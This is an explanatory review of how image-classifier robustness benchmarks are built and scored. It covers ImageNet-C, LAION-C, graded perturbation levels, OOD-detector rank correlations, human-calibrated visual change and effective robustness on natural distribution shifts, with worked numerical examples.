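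Counting similar perturbations separately can change how large a method's advantage appears. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) tested two networks on CIFAR-10-C, one trained normally and one trained on images with Gaussian noise. They left out the Gaussian noise test but kept three other kinds of noise. The noise-trained network averaged 81.2% and the ordinary one 76.3%, a lead of 4.9 points. But on low-contrast images, the noise-trained network scored 58.9% and the ordinary one 92.2%. The noise-trained network's average lead would shrink to 1.1 points if the three noises counted as one perturbation, and the ordinary network would be ahead if they were excluded.

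Hendrycks and Dietterich define robustness as average accuracy over perturbations, weighted by how often each occurs in the real world. Nobody knows these frequencies in general, so weighting every independent kind of damage equally would not necessarily give a better measure. In images from a security camera at night, for example, noise may well be more common than all other corruptions combined. The camera's owner would learn more from the error on each corruption than from any average.

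### What JPEG storage does to the noise

The stored ImageNet-C files that Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers to use are lightly compressed JPEGs, so every image has been perturbed by compression as well as by the intended corruption. Ford and colleagues found that this compression can greatly affect results, even though people can hardly see it. They trained Inception v3, a convolutional network, on photographs with Gaussian noise. At the strongest level of Gaussian noise, it scored 57% when they added the noise in memory, just before classification, and 10% on the released files.

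JPEG saves space by storing fine detail less exactly, and noise consists largely of fine detail. The compressed noise therefore has a different structure from the noise in the network's training images. Averaged over the five severity levels, the noise-trained network's accuracy on Gaussian noise fell from 67.5% on images corrupted in memory to 40.3% on the JPEG files. An ordinary Inception v3 fell only from 40.3% to 36.6%. Training on noise therefore improved accuracy by 27 points in memory but only 4 points on the files.

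Ford and colleagues attribute the difference to JPEG artefacts, but there may be another cause, such as a difference in image size or cropping between the two versions. On defocus-blurred images, the ordinary network scored 40.3% when the blur was applied in memory and 31.1% on the compressed files, although blurred images have little fine detail for compression to damage.

CIFAR-10-C avoids the problem because its files store pixel values without loss. Mintun and colleagues applied all their perturbations in memory, so their ImageNet-C error rates are not directly comparable with results from the released files. A paper that reports an ImageNet-C score needs to state which version it used.

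### LAION-C and models trained on web images

ImageNet-C was out of distribution for networks trained on ImageNet's mostly clean photographs. Many newer models train on hundreds of millions of images from the web, where blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures are common. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that ImageNet-C is no longer out of distribution for these models. They searched LAION-400M, a large collection of web images, for the names of ImageNet-C's perturbations and related terms, and easily found similar images.

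Mintun and colleagues' mixing experiment makes this argument more plausible. If a small share of noisy training images is enough to make a network robust to noise, a training set collected from the web may well contain enough such images.

Scores on ImageNet-C have risen a great deal. ResNet-50's results from 2019 correspond to about 39% accuracy, while Li and colleagues compared 40 models that each reached at least 60%. We can't tell from the scores how much of this increase comes from familiarity with the perturbations and how much from a better ability to handle new ones.

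Li and colleagues therefore designed six perturbations that should be rare even on the web. They have five levels each, like ImageNet-C's:

- Mosaic replaces each tile of the image with another picture of similar average colour.
- Glitched shifts parts of the image sideways and separates the colour channels.
- Vertical lines redraws the image as short, bent line segments.
- Geometric shapes covers it with circles, squares and stars.
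- Stickers covers it with small patches from other photographs.
- Luminance checkerboard makes alternate squares brighter and darker.

LAION-C applies these to 4,368 ImageNet validation images, which gives 131,040 altered images. It groups the original labels into 16 broad classes, such as "dog" and "boat", so that people can take the same test. Nineteen students saw each image for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to choose a class.

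| | Accuracy on LAION-C (%) |
|---|---|
| EVA-G, a large vision transformer | 67.5 |
| Best student | 55.2 |
| GPT-4o | 54.1 |
| Average student | 47.0 |
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet only | 19.9 |
| Guessing | 6.3 |

The models in the table are no longer the newest, but they already show that a strong network can outperform people on perturbations it was probably never trained on. This suggests that progress on ImageNet-C reflects more than exposure to noise and blur. The advantage varies with the perturbation. On the luminance checkerboard, the best network scored 98.6% and the best student 63.4%, but on mosaics the best student scored 58.0% and the best network 53.6%.

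Low scores don't prove that LAION-C is further from the training data, because a perturbation can also lower scores by destroying the object. To test for this, Li and colleagues trained a vision transformer on 336,000 images with the same six perturbations. Its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics and from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines, so most of these images still contain enough information for a correct answer. They also used a network's internal features to measure each collection's distance from LAION, which was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C. Some of that distance would exist without any perturbation, since ImageNet and LAION contain different photographs.

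The two suites still rank models in a broadly similar order. Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair, was 0.66 over the 40 models. If there are no ties, this means 83% of model pairs are in the same order on both suites.

LAION-C sacrifices some realism for novelty, since no ordinary camera produces a mosaic of other photographs. It is also debatable whether its strongest perturbations preserve the label. Li and colleagues set the strongest levels so that either people or a medium-sized vision transformer would do no better than guessing. At the strongest level, the geometric shapes and stickers cover more than 90% of the object. Some networks still classify it correctly, and Li and colleagues suspect that these networks use what remains of the background. A correct answer may then reflect only a learned association between an object and its usual background, such as boats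 and water.

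## Noise, rotation and low light in graded steps: how the chosen strength decides the result

ImageNet-C's summary score averages over five severity levels, so two classifiers can get the same score and still fail at different levels. In *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2023) measured accuracy at each level separately and found that a classifier's result at one level poorly predicts its result at the next.

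### Three graded sets

They made three test sets from MNIST and CIFAR-10, with level 0 as the unaltered images:

- NoisyMNIST adds Gaussian noise to the digits. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the noise's standard deviation rises in steps of 0.08, from 0.08 at level 1 to 0.8 at level 10.
- RotatedMNIST turns the digits by 10 to 80 degrees, in steps of 10.
- LowLightCIFAR10 darkens CIFAR-10 images and adds shot noise, since photographs taken in poor light are also noisier. It is the most realistic of the three.

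NoisyMNIST lowers contrast as well as adding noise, because the software clips values below 0 or above 1. A black pixel can therefore only get brighter, and a white one can only get darker. At level 10, the strongest, the background's average value rises from 0 to about 0.28 and the strokes' average falls from 1 to about 0.72, which removes more than half of the contrast.

### From level 4 to level 6

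Li and colleagues trained networks on clean digits and on digits with the mildest noise, level 1. They used ordinary training, which minimises the average error on the training images, and more than 20 methods designed to help a network cope with new kinds of data. For each method they trained 20 networks with different starting values and settings, then picked the three with the best accuracy at level 4, much as an engineer with only moderately noisy test images would. The table shows the chosen networks' results at level 4 and the next two levels, for a small four-layer convolutional network (CNN) and the much larger ResNet-50.

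| Accuracy (%) | CNN, level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 | ResNet-50, level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 77.8 | 47.7 | 26.5 | 97.4 | 84.0 | 54.8 |
| Spectral decoupling | 81.7 | 57.7 | 35.7 | 97.8 | 92.4 | 76.5 |
| CAD | 94.1 | 78.7 | 58.6 | 78.8 | 50.6 | 30.5 |
| Mixup | 93.2 | 84.1 | 69.2 | 85.4 | 49.2 | 26.6 |

Spectral decoupling penalises large raw outputs, CAD discourages a network from encoding which level an image came from, and Mixup trains on blends of two images.

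With ordinary training, the small network lost 30 points between levels 4 and 5 and another 21 between levels 5 and 6. ResNet-50 started much higher but still lost 43 points over the same two steps. However, its results at level 6 varied widely between networks, with a standard deviation of about 15 points. Li and colleagues call the change from level 4 to level 5 slight, but that depends on the scale, since the noise's standard deviation rises by a quarter, from 0.32 to 0.40, and its variance by more than half.

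The best method also depends on the level and the network. On the small network, CAD and Mixup were about equal at level 4, but Mixup was 11 points ahead at level 6. On ResNet-50, both did worse than ordinary training at all three levels.

Li and colleagues attribute the sudden drops to the features that a network relies on. They compared small networks trained ordinarily and with CAD, the worst and best methods at level 10, using Grad-CAM, which marks the image regions that most influenced an answer. Both networks recognised clean digits very accurately, but the ordinary one relied on small local details, while the CAD one relied more on the digit's overall shape. Noise destroys local details first because averaging over fewer pixels removes less of it. At level 5, averaging 9 pixels leaves noise of about 0.13, while averaging 100 leaves 0.04 (ignoring clipping). A network that depends on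 small details can therefore do well until the noise hides them, and then fail quickly. This explanation is plausible, but heat maps of a few example digits are weak evidence for it, and it does not predict the level at which a given network will fail.

### How one level or an average reverses a ranking

The chosen perturbation strength can decide which of two classifiers scores higher. In a hypothetical example, classifier A is very accurate under mild perturbation, but its accuracy collapses as the strength increases, while classifier B starts out less accurate but declines slowly.

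| Strength | A (%) | B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 88 |
| 2 | 93 | 84 |
| 3 | 88 | 79 |
| 4 | 60 | 72 |
| 5 | 30 | 62 |
| Average of 1 to 4 | 84.0 | 80.8 |
| Average of 1 to 5 | 73.2 | 77.0 |

A is better by 9 points at strength 3, but B is better by 12 at strength 4, so a test at only one strength can favor either classifier. Averaging doesn't solve this, because which classifier has the higher average depends on whether strength 5 is included. Anyone choosing between A and B needs the results at every strength and some idea of which strengths the classifier will encounter.

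### Training on strong shifts

Li and colleagues tested whether a network that learns to handle the strongest shift also handles all the milder ones. They trained networks on clean images together with images from a single higher shift level.

As expected, training on strong noise helped at every milder level of NoisyMNIST. Contrary to that expectation, RotatedMNIST networks trained on upright digits and digits turned by 80 degrees could do worse at the smallest angles than networks trained on upright digits alone. On LowLightCIFAR10, adding level 5 to the training data helped at the milder levels, but adding level 10 lowered accuracy there and even on clean images. Results from an additional test with impulse noise on MNIST resembled those on LowLightCIFAR10, so even two kinds of noise on the same digits can have different effects.

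The difference probably arises because whatever remains visible in a very noisy digit is also visible in a slightly noisy one. A digit turned by 80 degrees has its strokes in different places from one turned by 20, so a network that learns the first learns little about the second. The amount of data may also matter, since the MNIST networks always trained on 60,000 images in total and adding a second level halved the number of upright digits.

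### CLIP and ImageNet pretraining at mild shifts

Li and colleagues also tested pretrained networks. One group came from CLIP, a vision-language model that OpenAI trained on web images and their captions, and another was pretrained on ImageNet. They kept each network's features fixed and trained only a linear classifier on top, a procedure called linear probing.

On clean MNIST digits, the pretrained networks did as well as networks trained from scratch. But at level 1 of NoisyMNIST, the CLIP version of ResNet-50 scored more than 40 points lower than the version trained from scratch on the same clean digits. With rotation, however, the pretrained networks were only slightly worse at small and moderate angles and much better at large ones.

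Li and colleagues suggest that Gaussian noise is rare in CLIP's training images. The LAION-C paper argues that noisy pictures are common on the web, but noisy photographs can be common even if noisy digits are rare. Adding level 1 images to the training data greatly improved the ImageNet-pretrained networks on noisy digits. Only the linear classifier had changed, so the fixed features must still have contained much of the information needed to recognise the digits.

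Li and colleagues compared CLIP with ImageNet pretraining on photographs of 15 bird species from ImageNet, made harder by either adding noise or reducing the resolution. CLIP was only slightly behind at mild strengths, but the gap widened as the shift grew, so a test at one mild level would have shown almost no difference. The comparison favours the ImageNet networks, which had already learned to name these 15 species. The test set has only 750 images, so a gap of a few points at mild strengths could be due to chance. The researchers used only linear probing, so the results don't show how CLIP would do if its features were trained further.

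### Does a detector's confidence fall as strength rises?

Graded perturbations can also test OOD detectors. At small strengths, every detector gives altered and unaltered images almost the same scores, so its AUROC is close to 50%. Xu-Darme and colleagues therefore average a detector's confidence over all test images at each strength and check whether the average falls steadily as the strength rises.

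They measure this with Spearman's rank correlation, which replaces the values by their ranks. With n different strengths,

r = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)),

where dᵢ is the difference between the rank of a strength and the rank of the average confidence at that strength. For example, if the average confidence at five rising strengths is 0.90, 0.85, 0.70, 0.75 and 0.40, the strengths have ranks 1 to 5 and the confidences have ranks 5, 4, 2, 3 and 1. The squared differences add up to 38, so r = 1 − 228/120 = −0.9. A steady fall gives −1, and the one small rise in the example costs 0.1.

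Ranks allow comparisons between detectors whose scores have different scales. But they don't reflect the size of the fall, so a detector would also score −1 if its confidence fell only from 0.900 to 0.899 without ever rising.

The table shows some results for ImageNet. The ideal value for brightness is +1 instead of −1 because its scale runs from dark to normal.

| Rank correlation | Noise | Blur | Brightness | Rotation, 0 to 180 degrees |
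|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Maximum softmax probability | +0.71 | −1.00 | +1.00 | −0.77 |
| Mahalanobis | −1.00 | +0.98 | −0.35 | −0.16 |
| Nearest neighbours | −0.99 | −1.00 | +1.00 | −0.50 |
| CODE | −0.85 | −0.93 | +1.00 | −0.85 |

The softmax score's confidence tended to rise with noise, and the Mahalanobis detector's confidence rose with blur. CODE, Xu-Darme and colleagues' own method, looks for parts typical of the predicted class, such as a bird's wings. It had the best average over all perturbations and datasets, 0.75 after adjusting for the expected sign, but its AUROC on ordinary cross-dataset pairs was middling.

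Rotation gave the weakest results. On CIFAR-100, no detector did better than −0.32. Average confidence fell at first but rose again to local peaks at 45 degrees for CIFAR-10, 90 degrees for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and 180 degrees for MNIST. *Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Pattern Identification* (Xu-Darme, Girard-Satabin and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, reports another peak at 180 degrees for photographs of cars.

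The benchmark relies on the assumption that a higher strength always takes an image further from the training data. This is reasonable for noise but doubtful for rotation. A photograph turned by 90 degrees still has horizontal and vertical edges, and it lacks the blur and missing corners of one turned by 45 degrees. A weak correlation for rotation may therefore be the fault of the scale rather than the detector. The benchmark's ideal correlation of −1 is also the wrong target if a detector should accept altered pictures of known classes.

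The result also depends on the classifier behind the detector. On bird photographs, the energy score's correlation with noise was +0.12 for a ResNet-50 and −1.00 for a VGG-19, although the two networks were almost equally accurate on clean images (83.6% and 83.0%). Xu-Darme and colleagues recommend testing every detector on several network designs.

### Strength measured by visible change

A perturbation's setting describes what the software does, which may differ from what a viewer notices. Brightening a dark photograph can make the object easier to see, while the same setting on a bright photograph can wash it out. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, therefore define strength by the visible change in each image:

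visual change = max(0, 1 − VIF).

Visual information fidelity (VIF) is an existing measure of image quality. It estimates how much information a person could extract from the altered image and divides this by the estimate for the original. To make these estimates, it separates both images into coarse and fine detail and treats the alteration as a weakening of each part plus added noise. A visual change of 0 means the image looks no worse than before, and 1 means all the original visual information is gone.

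Hu and colleagues then tested how much visible change people tolerate. About 2,000 online participants saw each image for 0.2 seconds and decided whether it showed a car. The table gives the visual change at which their accuracy fell significantly below their accuracy on the original images.

| Perturbation | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.60 |
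| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | not tested |
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | not tested |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | not tested |

People tolerated less change in the small CIFAR-10 images, which contain less detail, so a limit measured on one collection can't be used for another. The limits for ImageNet range from 0.48 to 0.98 across perturbations, so the same amount of visual change can be more difficult under one perturbation than another. The measure is safer for comparing levels of a single perturbation.

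Hu and colleagues use these limits to require that a classifier's accuracy not fall under any change that leaves people's accuracy intact. None of the 13 networks they tested met this requirement with 95% confidence. The range tested also affected the rankings. On CIFAR-10-C's JPEG-compressed images, which cover a smaller range than people tolerate, a network called RLAT was the most accurate of seven. Over the full range that people tolerate, at least four of the others were more accurate.

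### Accuracy over the whole visible range

Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, extended the method to 14 perturbations and 16 classes, with 7,718 participants. Instead of choosing levels, they measure accuracy over the whole range of visual change:

1. Draw a random photograph and a random setting, apply the perturbation and compute the visual change. Repeat this 50,000 times.
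2. Sort the altered images into 40 groups by visual change and compute the classifier's accuracy in each group.
3. Fit a smooth curve that never rises, starting from the accuracy on clean images.
4. Take the area under the curve between 0 and 1 as the score.

Each part of the strength range gets equal weight, however many images fall into it. An ordinary average over all images gives more weight to the strengths that are more common in the test set.

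Measured with the same groups, ImageNet-C covers 56% of the range for Gaussian blur, 44% for Gaussian noise and 33% for motion blur. Its Gaussian noise images contain almost no visual changes below 0.5, which affects rankings. SIN, a ResNet-50 trained on photographs repainted in other textures, had a higher accuracy on these images than SIN_IN_IN, a related network whose training also included ordinary photographs, but SIN_IN_IN did better over the whole range.

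People's accuracy fell very slowly up to a turning point, at a visual change of about 0.8 for noise, and then dropped quickly. No network matched human accuracy over the whole range, though the best three did better than people on Gaussian noise when the visual change was above about 0.85. The participants saw each image for only a fifth of a second, so they might have done better with more time.

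The study also found a pair of crossing curves under uniform noise. The vision transformer DeiT-B was more accurate than the smaller DeiT-S up to a visual change of 0.8, then fell well below it. Shen and colleagues describe such cases with two numbers. The first is the share of the area under people's curve that the network also covers, and the second is the share of the area under the network's curve that lies above people's curve. DeiT-B did better on the first and DeiT-S on the second.

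Visual change does not work as a measure for rotation or other movements, because VIF compares the two images position by position. Siedel, Gupta and colleagues (2025) had a similar problem in *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing*, where they wanted to lower the confidence of training labels as images became more distorted. They tried five other measures of image similarity. Some matched people's or a network's accuracy on geometric changes and others matched it on colour changes, but none worked for both. For rotation, they could instead use published measurements of how accurately people recognise turned images.

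### Equal steps in a setting

Even for a single perturbation, equal steps in the setting seldom produce equal steps in difficulty, partly because of the perturbation's formula. In the shot and impulse noise that Shen and colleagues used, the amount of noise grows exponentially with the setting, so drawing settings evenly gave them many strongly altered images and hardly any mild ones.

The blur in Xu-Darme and colleagues' benchmark has the opposite problem. Its nine settings run from 0 to 10, but each new pixel is a weighted average of only the 3 × 3 pixels around it. The central pixel has practically all the weight at a setting of 0.1, about 13% at 2, and about 11% at 10, the same as each of its neighbours. The settings 0 and 0.1 therefore produce the same image, and 5 and 10 produce nearly the same one, yet the rank correlation treats them as separate steps.

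The other cause of uneven losses is the classifier's response. The noise in NoisyMNIST grows evenly, but the small network lost 30 points over one step and 21 over another of the same size. Builders can space the levels differently. For the bird photographs, Li and colleagues multiplied the resolution by 0.8 at each level, so the first step removes 51 pixels from a width of 256 and the fifth removes 21. Shen and colleagues describe a way to space the visual changes evenly, which repeatedly fits the relation between setting and visual change and draws new settings from it. They consider this method to require a lot of computation. A builder could also choose settings so that a reference network loses the same amount of accuracy at each step, though the steps would then be equal only for that network.

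### Floors and ceilings

If every classifier scores almost perfectly at one level, this ceiling effect can hide large differences between methods. At level 4 of NoisyMNIST, ResNet-50 scored 97.4% with ordinary training and 97.8% with spectral decoupling, but at level 6 the two methods were 22 points apart.

If the task is easy, every network can score near the maximum, even on noisy images. Hu and colleagues' networks only had to decide whether an image showed a car, and within the range of Gaussian noise that people tolerate, all six ImageNet networks scored between 99.1% and 99.6%. Only half a percentage point separates the best from the worst, so their ranking could easily be different on a harder task.

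At the other end, a floor effect occurs when all classifiers are close to guessing. With equally common classes, guessing gives an accuracy of 50% for two classes, 10% for ten and 0.1% for ImageNet's thousand. The small network's 26.5% at level 6 of NoisyMNIST is therefore not far above the 10% guessing rate, while 26.5% on ImageNet would be 265 times the guessing rate.

Levels at the floor or the ceiling also shrink the average gap between classifiers. In the invented example, B led A by an average of 3.8 points over five strengths. If the builder added five very mild or very strong levels at which A and B scored the same, the lead would fall to 1.9 points. A short trial with a few different networks can show which strengths separate them, and the builder can then place most of the levels there.

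Strong perturbations can also reduce people's accuracy. Siedel and colleagues cite a study of partly covered objects in which accuracy stayed high under mild and moderate covering but fell towards chance when more of the object was covered. When people can only guess, the perturbation may no longer preserve the label, so a classifier's errors at that strength are weak evidence of a fault.

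## Do perturbation scores predict performance on real shifts?

Two large comparisons seem to disagree about whether classifiers that cope with artificial noise and fog also cope with the pictures they meet in use. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave et al., 2020) tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions and found little or no transfer from synthetic to natural shifts. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader et al., 2025) found that models which do well on artificially perturbed street scenes also tend to do well on real ones in bad weather. Both results can be right because the two studies measured different things.

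### Effective robustness

Taori and colleagues call a shift natural if the test set contains only unmodified images, and synthetic if somebody altered the images to test robustness. As with ImageNet-C's mCE, a raw score on either kind of set depends on both a model's robustness and its general quality. In their example, model A scores 80% on ordinary images and 75% on shifted ones, while model B scores 90% and 76%. B is slightly better on the shifted images, but its score fell 14 points under the shift, while A's fell only 5.

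To separate the two, they first work out how well an unremarkable model would do. They took 78 standard models, which had trained on ImageNet without any technique for improving robustness, and fitted a straight line to their ordinary and shifted accuracies after transforming both with log(a / (1 − a)). Let β(x) be the shifted accuracy that this line predicts for a model with ordinary accuracy x. A model's effective robustness is then

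ρ = shifted accuracy − β(ordinary accuracy).

Suppose the fitted line were log(β / (1 − β)) = log(x / (1 − x)) − 0.6, where the 0.6 is invented. The two models would compare as follows.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy (%) | 80 | 90 |
| Shifted accuracy (%) | 75 | 76 |
| Shifted accuracy predicted by the line (%) | 68.7 | 83.2 |
| Effective robustness (points) | +6.3 | −7.2 |

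A technique can raise effective robustness and still be useless if it greatly lowers accuracy on the standard test set and slightly lowers accuracy on the shifted one. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is a model's accuracy on the shifted test set with the technique minus its accuracy there without it. A useful technique should make both effective and relative robustness positive.

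### 204 models on natural shifts

The natural test sets included ImageNetV2, whose creators followed ImageNet's original collection procedure as closely as they could, and ObjectNet, which shows objects in a variety of scenes. Others consisted of video frames. For two of the video sets, Taori and colleagues scored each model on its worst answer among about twenty neighbouring frames that look nearly the same to a person.

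Ordinary accuracy predicted accuracy on the new datasets very well. The squared correlation r², which is 1 for a perfect linear fit, rounded to 1.00 on ImageNetV2 and was 0.95 on ObjectNet. Most models with a robustness technique lay close to the same line as the standard models. Any gain they showed over older models on ImageNetV2 was about what their ordinary accuracy would predict.

The main exceptions had trained on far more data. On ImageNetV2, a network trained on 11,000 classes had an effective robustness of 2.1 points, and several trained on a billion Instagram images had 1.5. EfficientNet-L2, trained with 300 million images from Google's JFT collection, had 1.1, so its accuracy fell by 7.5 points instead of the expected 8.6. But another network trained on JFT had −0.2, so the amount of data can't be the whole explanation.

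Taori and colleagues also trained networks on between a half and a thirty-second of ImageNet, and on subsets with fewer classes. Accuracy fell, but effective robustness on ImageNetV2 did not change. Adding more images of the same kind therefore seems to raise accuracy on both test sets without raising ImageNetV2 accuracy above what ImageNet accuracy predicts. However, they could only test datasets smaller than ImageNet this way, and larger ones might improve effective robustness.

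Training against adversarial noise had mixed results on the two sets of neighbouring video frames. The trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 and 4.9 points. But the ResNet-50 versions had an average relative robustness of −8.5 and −0.7 points, so the ordinary ResNet-50 still recognised more of the difficult frames.

Taori and colleagues then asked whether robustness to synthetic shifts predicts robustness to natural ones. They computed each model's effective robustness on 38 kinds of perturbation, including all of ImageNet-C's, and compared it with the same model's effective robustness on ImageNetV2. For models with a robustness technique or extra data, the correlation was 0.24, so effective robustness to the perturbations accounted for about 6% of the variation in effective robustness on ImageNetV2. For adversarial attacks, the correlation was −0.05.

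Accuracy under Gaussian blur or changed brightness was more closely related to accuracy on the new datasets than the average across perturbations was, but no perturbation predicted every natural shift. Models trained on blurred or brightened images did not gain substantial effective robustness, so the relation doesn't seem to be causal.

These correlations are low partly because they were measured on ImageNetV2. Effective robustness hardly varies there, with the best large models only about two points above the line, so a perturbation score has little to predict. The cause of the accuracy loss on ImageNetV2 is also in dispute. People recognise its images about as well as ImageNet's, which suggests that the loss comes from the networks. But Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, cite an estimate that statistical bias in ImageNetV2's construction explains most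 of the usual loss of 11 to 14 points, and that only 3.6 points would remain after a correction. If that is right, ImageNetV2 contains little real shift for a robustness technique to overcome.

### Where the straight line fails

Effective robustness makes sense only if standard models follow a line when their accuracy on the shifted test set is plotted against their accuracy on the ordinary one. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) checked this on several pairs of test sets with more than 3,000 trained models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to vision transformers. It reports R² on a scale much like the one above.

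| Training set | Shifted test set | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a repeat of the original collection | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, the same classes from ImageNet | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C, fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C, brightness | 0.940 | 519 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise | 0.44 | not stated |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 | 219 |

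Longer training, different settings and more CIFAR-10 images all changed models' accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.2, but the linear relationship between the two accuracies stayed the same. The most striking exception to this pattern was Gaussian noise, where two models with the same CIFAR-10 accuracy could differ widely on noisy images.

Miller and colleagues explain both cases with a simple mathematical model. Imagine that the images of two classes form two round Gaussian clouds, and that a linear classifier draws a flat boundary between them. Its accuracy depends on how many standard deviations lie between the centre of a cloud and the boundary. Now let a shift multiply the distance between the centres by α and the standard deviation by γ, and also push the centres in a random direction. If Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution below z, then

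Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ (α / γ) × Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy).

The random push hardly matters when images have many pixels, because a random direction in a space of many dimensions is nearly at right angles to any direction the classifier uses. A classifier with 95% accuracy has a margin of 1.64 standard deviations. With α / γ = 0.7, the margin shrinks to 1.15, which gives 87.5% accuracy. A classifier with 80% accuracy drops to 72%. Every linear classifier falls on the same line, whatever its training method.

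The argument holds only if the shift stretches the clouds by the same factor in every direction. Gaussian noise doesn't do this to real images, which vary much more in some directions than in others. For example, one hypothetical classifier might rely on a coarse feature whose class average lies 2 units from the boundary with a standard deviation of 2, and another on a fine detail whose average lies 0.2 units away with a standard deviation of 0.2. Both averages are one standard deviation from the boundary, so both classifiers score 84%. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each feature lowers the first classifier's accuracy to 81% and the second's to 58%.

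To test the explanation, Miller and colleagues made a second noisy version of CIFAR-10 in which the noise had the same covariance as the images, so it was stronger where the images vary more. R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93. This is good evidence that the noise's covariance matters, although real networks are not linear. Effective robustness to ordinary Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10 is therefore hard to interpret, because the baseline predicts so little. The problem may be less severe for larger images, since every perturbation gave a closer linear fit on ImageNet-C than on CIFAR-10-C.

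The linear relationship between ordinary and shifted accuracy can also fail on natural shifts. In Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images for detecting breast cancer, the shifted test set comes from a hospital that contributed no training images. Models with 95% ordinary accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, the level of random guessing, to 95% on the new hospital's images.

### Real blur, artworks and French shopfronts

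Hendrycks and colleagues wrote partly to dispute an early version of Taori and colleagues' paper. They collected new natural test sets and found that techniques that improve ImageNet-C scores also help on some of them.

Real Blurry Images, a set of 1,000 Flickr photographs in 100 ImageNet classes, was the closest match to a synthetic perturbation. Every technique that helped on ImageNet-C also helped here: larger networks, extra training data, attention layers, and varied data augmentation. A ResNet-50 trained with both DeepAugment and AugMix had the lowest error on the real blur and also set a record on ImageNet-C. An error rate measured on 1,000 images has a margin of error of up to three percentage points, so the set is better for confirming large gains than for ranking similar models.

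ImageNet-R contains 30,000 paintings, sculptures, toys and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. A sculpture of a dog differs from a photograph of a dog mostly in texture, which no ImageNet-C perturbation imitates directly. The shifts in StreetView StoreFronts are even less like pixel-level changes. Classifiers identify the type of business from a photograph of the storefront, after training on images from the United States, Canada and Mexico. The table gives error rates for ResNet-50.

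| Error (%) | ImageNet, same 200 classes | ImageNet-R | Shopfronts, North America | Shopfronts, France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 7.9 | 63.9 | 27.2 | 56.7 |
| Speckle noise | 8.1 | 62.1 | 28.5 | 57.4 |
| Style transfer | 8.9 | 58.5 | 29.9 | 59.3 |
| AugMix | 7.1 | 58.9 | 26.6 | 55.4 |
| DeepAugment | 7.5 | 57.8 | 30.5 | 59.1 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 8.0 | 53.2 | not tested | not tested |

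Style transfer repaints training photographs in the style of artworks. DeepAugment with AugMix lowered the error on ImageNet-R by almost 11 points but left the error on ordinary images almost unchanged, so better ordinary accuracy can't explain the gain. On the French shopfronts, errors roughly doubled regardless of the training method. French shops differ from North American ones in architecture and design, and distorting the pixels in a photo of a Canadian pharmacy doesn't make it look like a French one.

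The shopfront photographs also test the effect of a real camera change, because Google had changed its equipment. Pictures from the older camera raised the standard network's error only from 27.2% to 28.6%, and none of the augmentations clearly reduced that increase. Hendrycks and colleagues found a similar pattern in a set of clothing photographs that vary the zoom, the viewpoint and how much of the garment is hidden. Augmentation improved performance on these photographs, but by about as much as it improved ordinary performance.

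In the later version of their paper, Taori and colleagues also measured effective robustness on ImageNet-R. DeepAugment with AugMix reached 11.2 points, and one adversarially trained network reached 22.7 with a relative robustness of 5.7. The two groups therefore agree that some techniques help on artworks, but they differ in emphasis. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that ImageNet-C is a sound stand-in for real-world robustness, while Taori and colleagues conclude that an average over many perturbations is not a comprehensive measure of it. The results fit the narrower claim that perturbation scores predict performance on natural shifts that change texture or sharpness, but not on shifts that change what is in the picture.

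All these models date from 2020 or earlier, and most were trained only on ImageNet, so the results may not hold for networks trained on web images.

### Street scenes in real and synthetic weather

Agnihotri and colleagues studied semantic segmentation, in which a model assigns every pixel of an image to a class such as road, car or pedestrian. The usual score is the mean intersection over union, which takes the number of pixels that both the model and the human annotator assigned to a class, divides it by the number that at least one of them assigned to that class, and averages this ratio over the classes.

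Their models had trained on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes from Germany and neighbouring countries in ordinary weather. They list 26 combinations of architecture and feature extractor, some of which they ran at two image sizes. They tested each one in two ways:

- on Cityscapes' 500 validation images with ImageNet-C's 15 perturbations, all at severity 3
- on ACDC, a collection of photographs of similar scenes taken at night and in real fog, rain and snow.

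| Synthetic score | Real score | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the 15 perturbations | ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

The correlation with ACDC was slightly higher with each model's score on its worst perturbation instead of its mean score. The paper concludes that synthetic perturbations are a reliable proxy for real ones when comparing models, though not for every type of weather.

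The snow result is surprising because the synthetic snow looks quite different from real snow to a person. A perturbation may not need to look realistic if it and the real shift do similar damage to the features that models use. This might also explain why synthetic frost, which overlays a partly transparent picture of ice crystals, matched real fog better than synthetic fog did.

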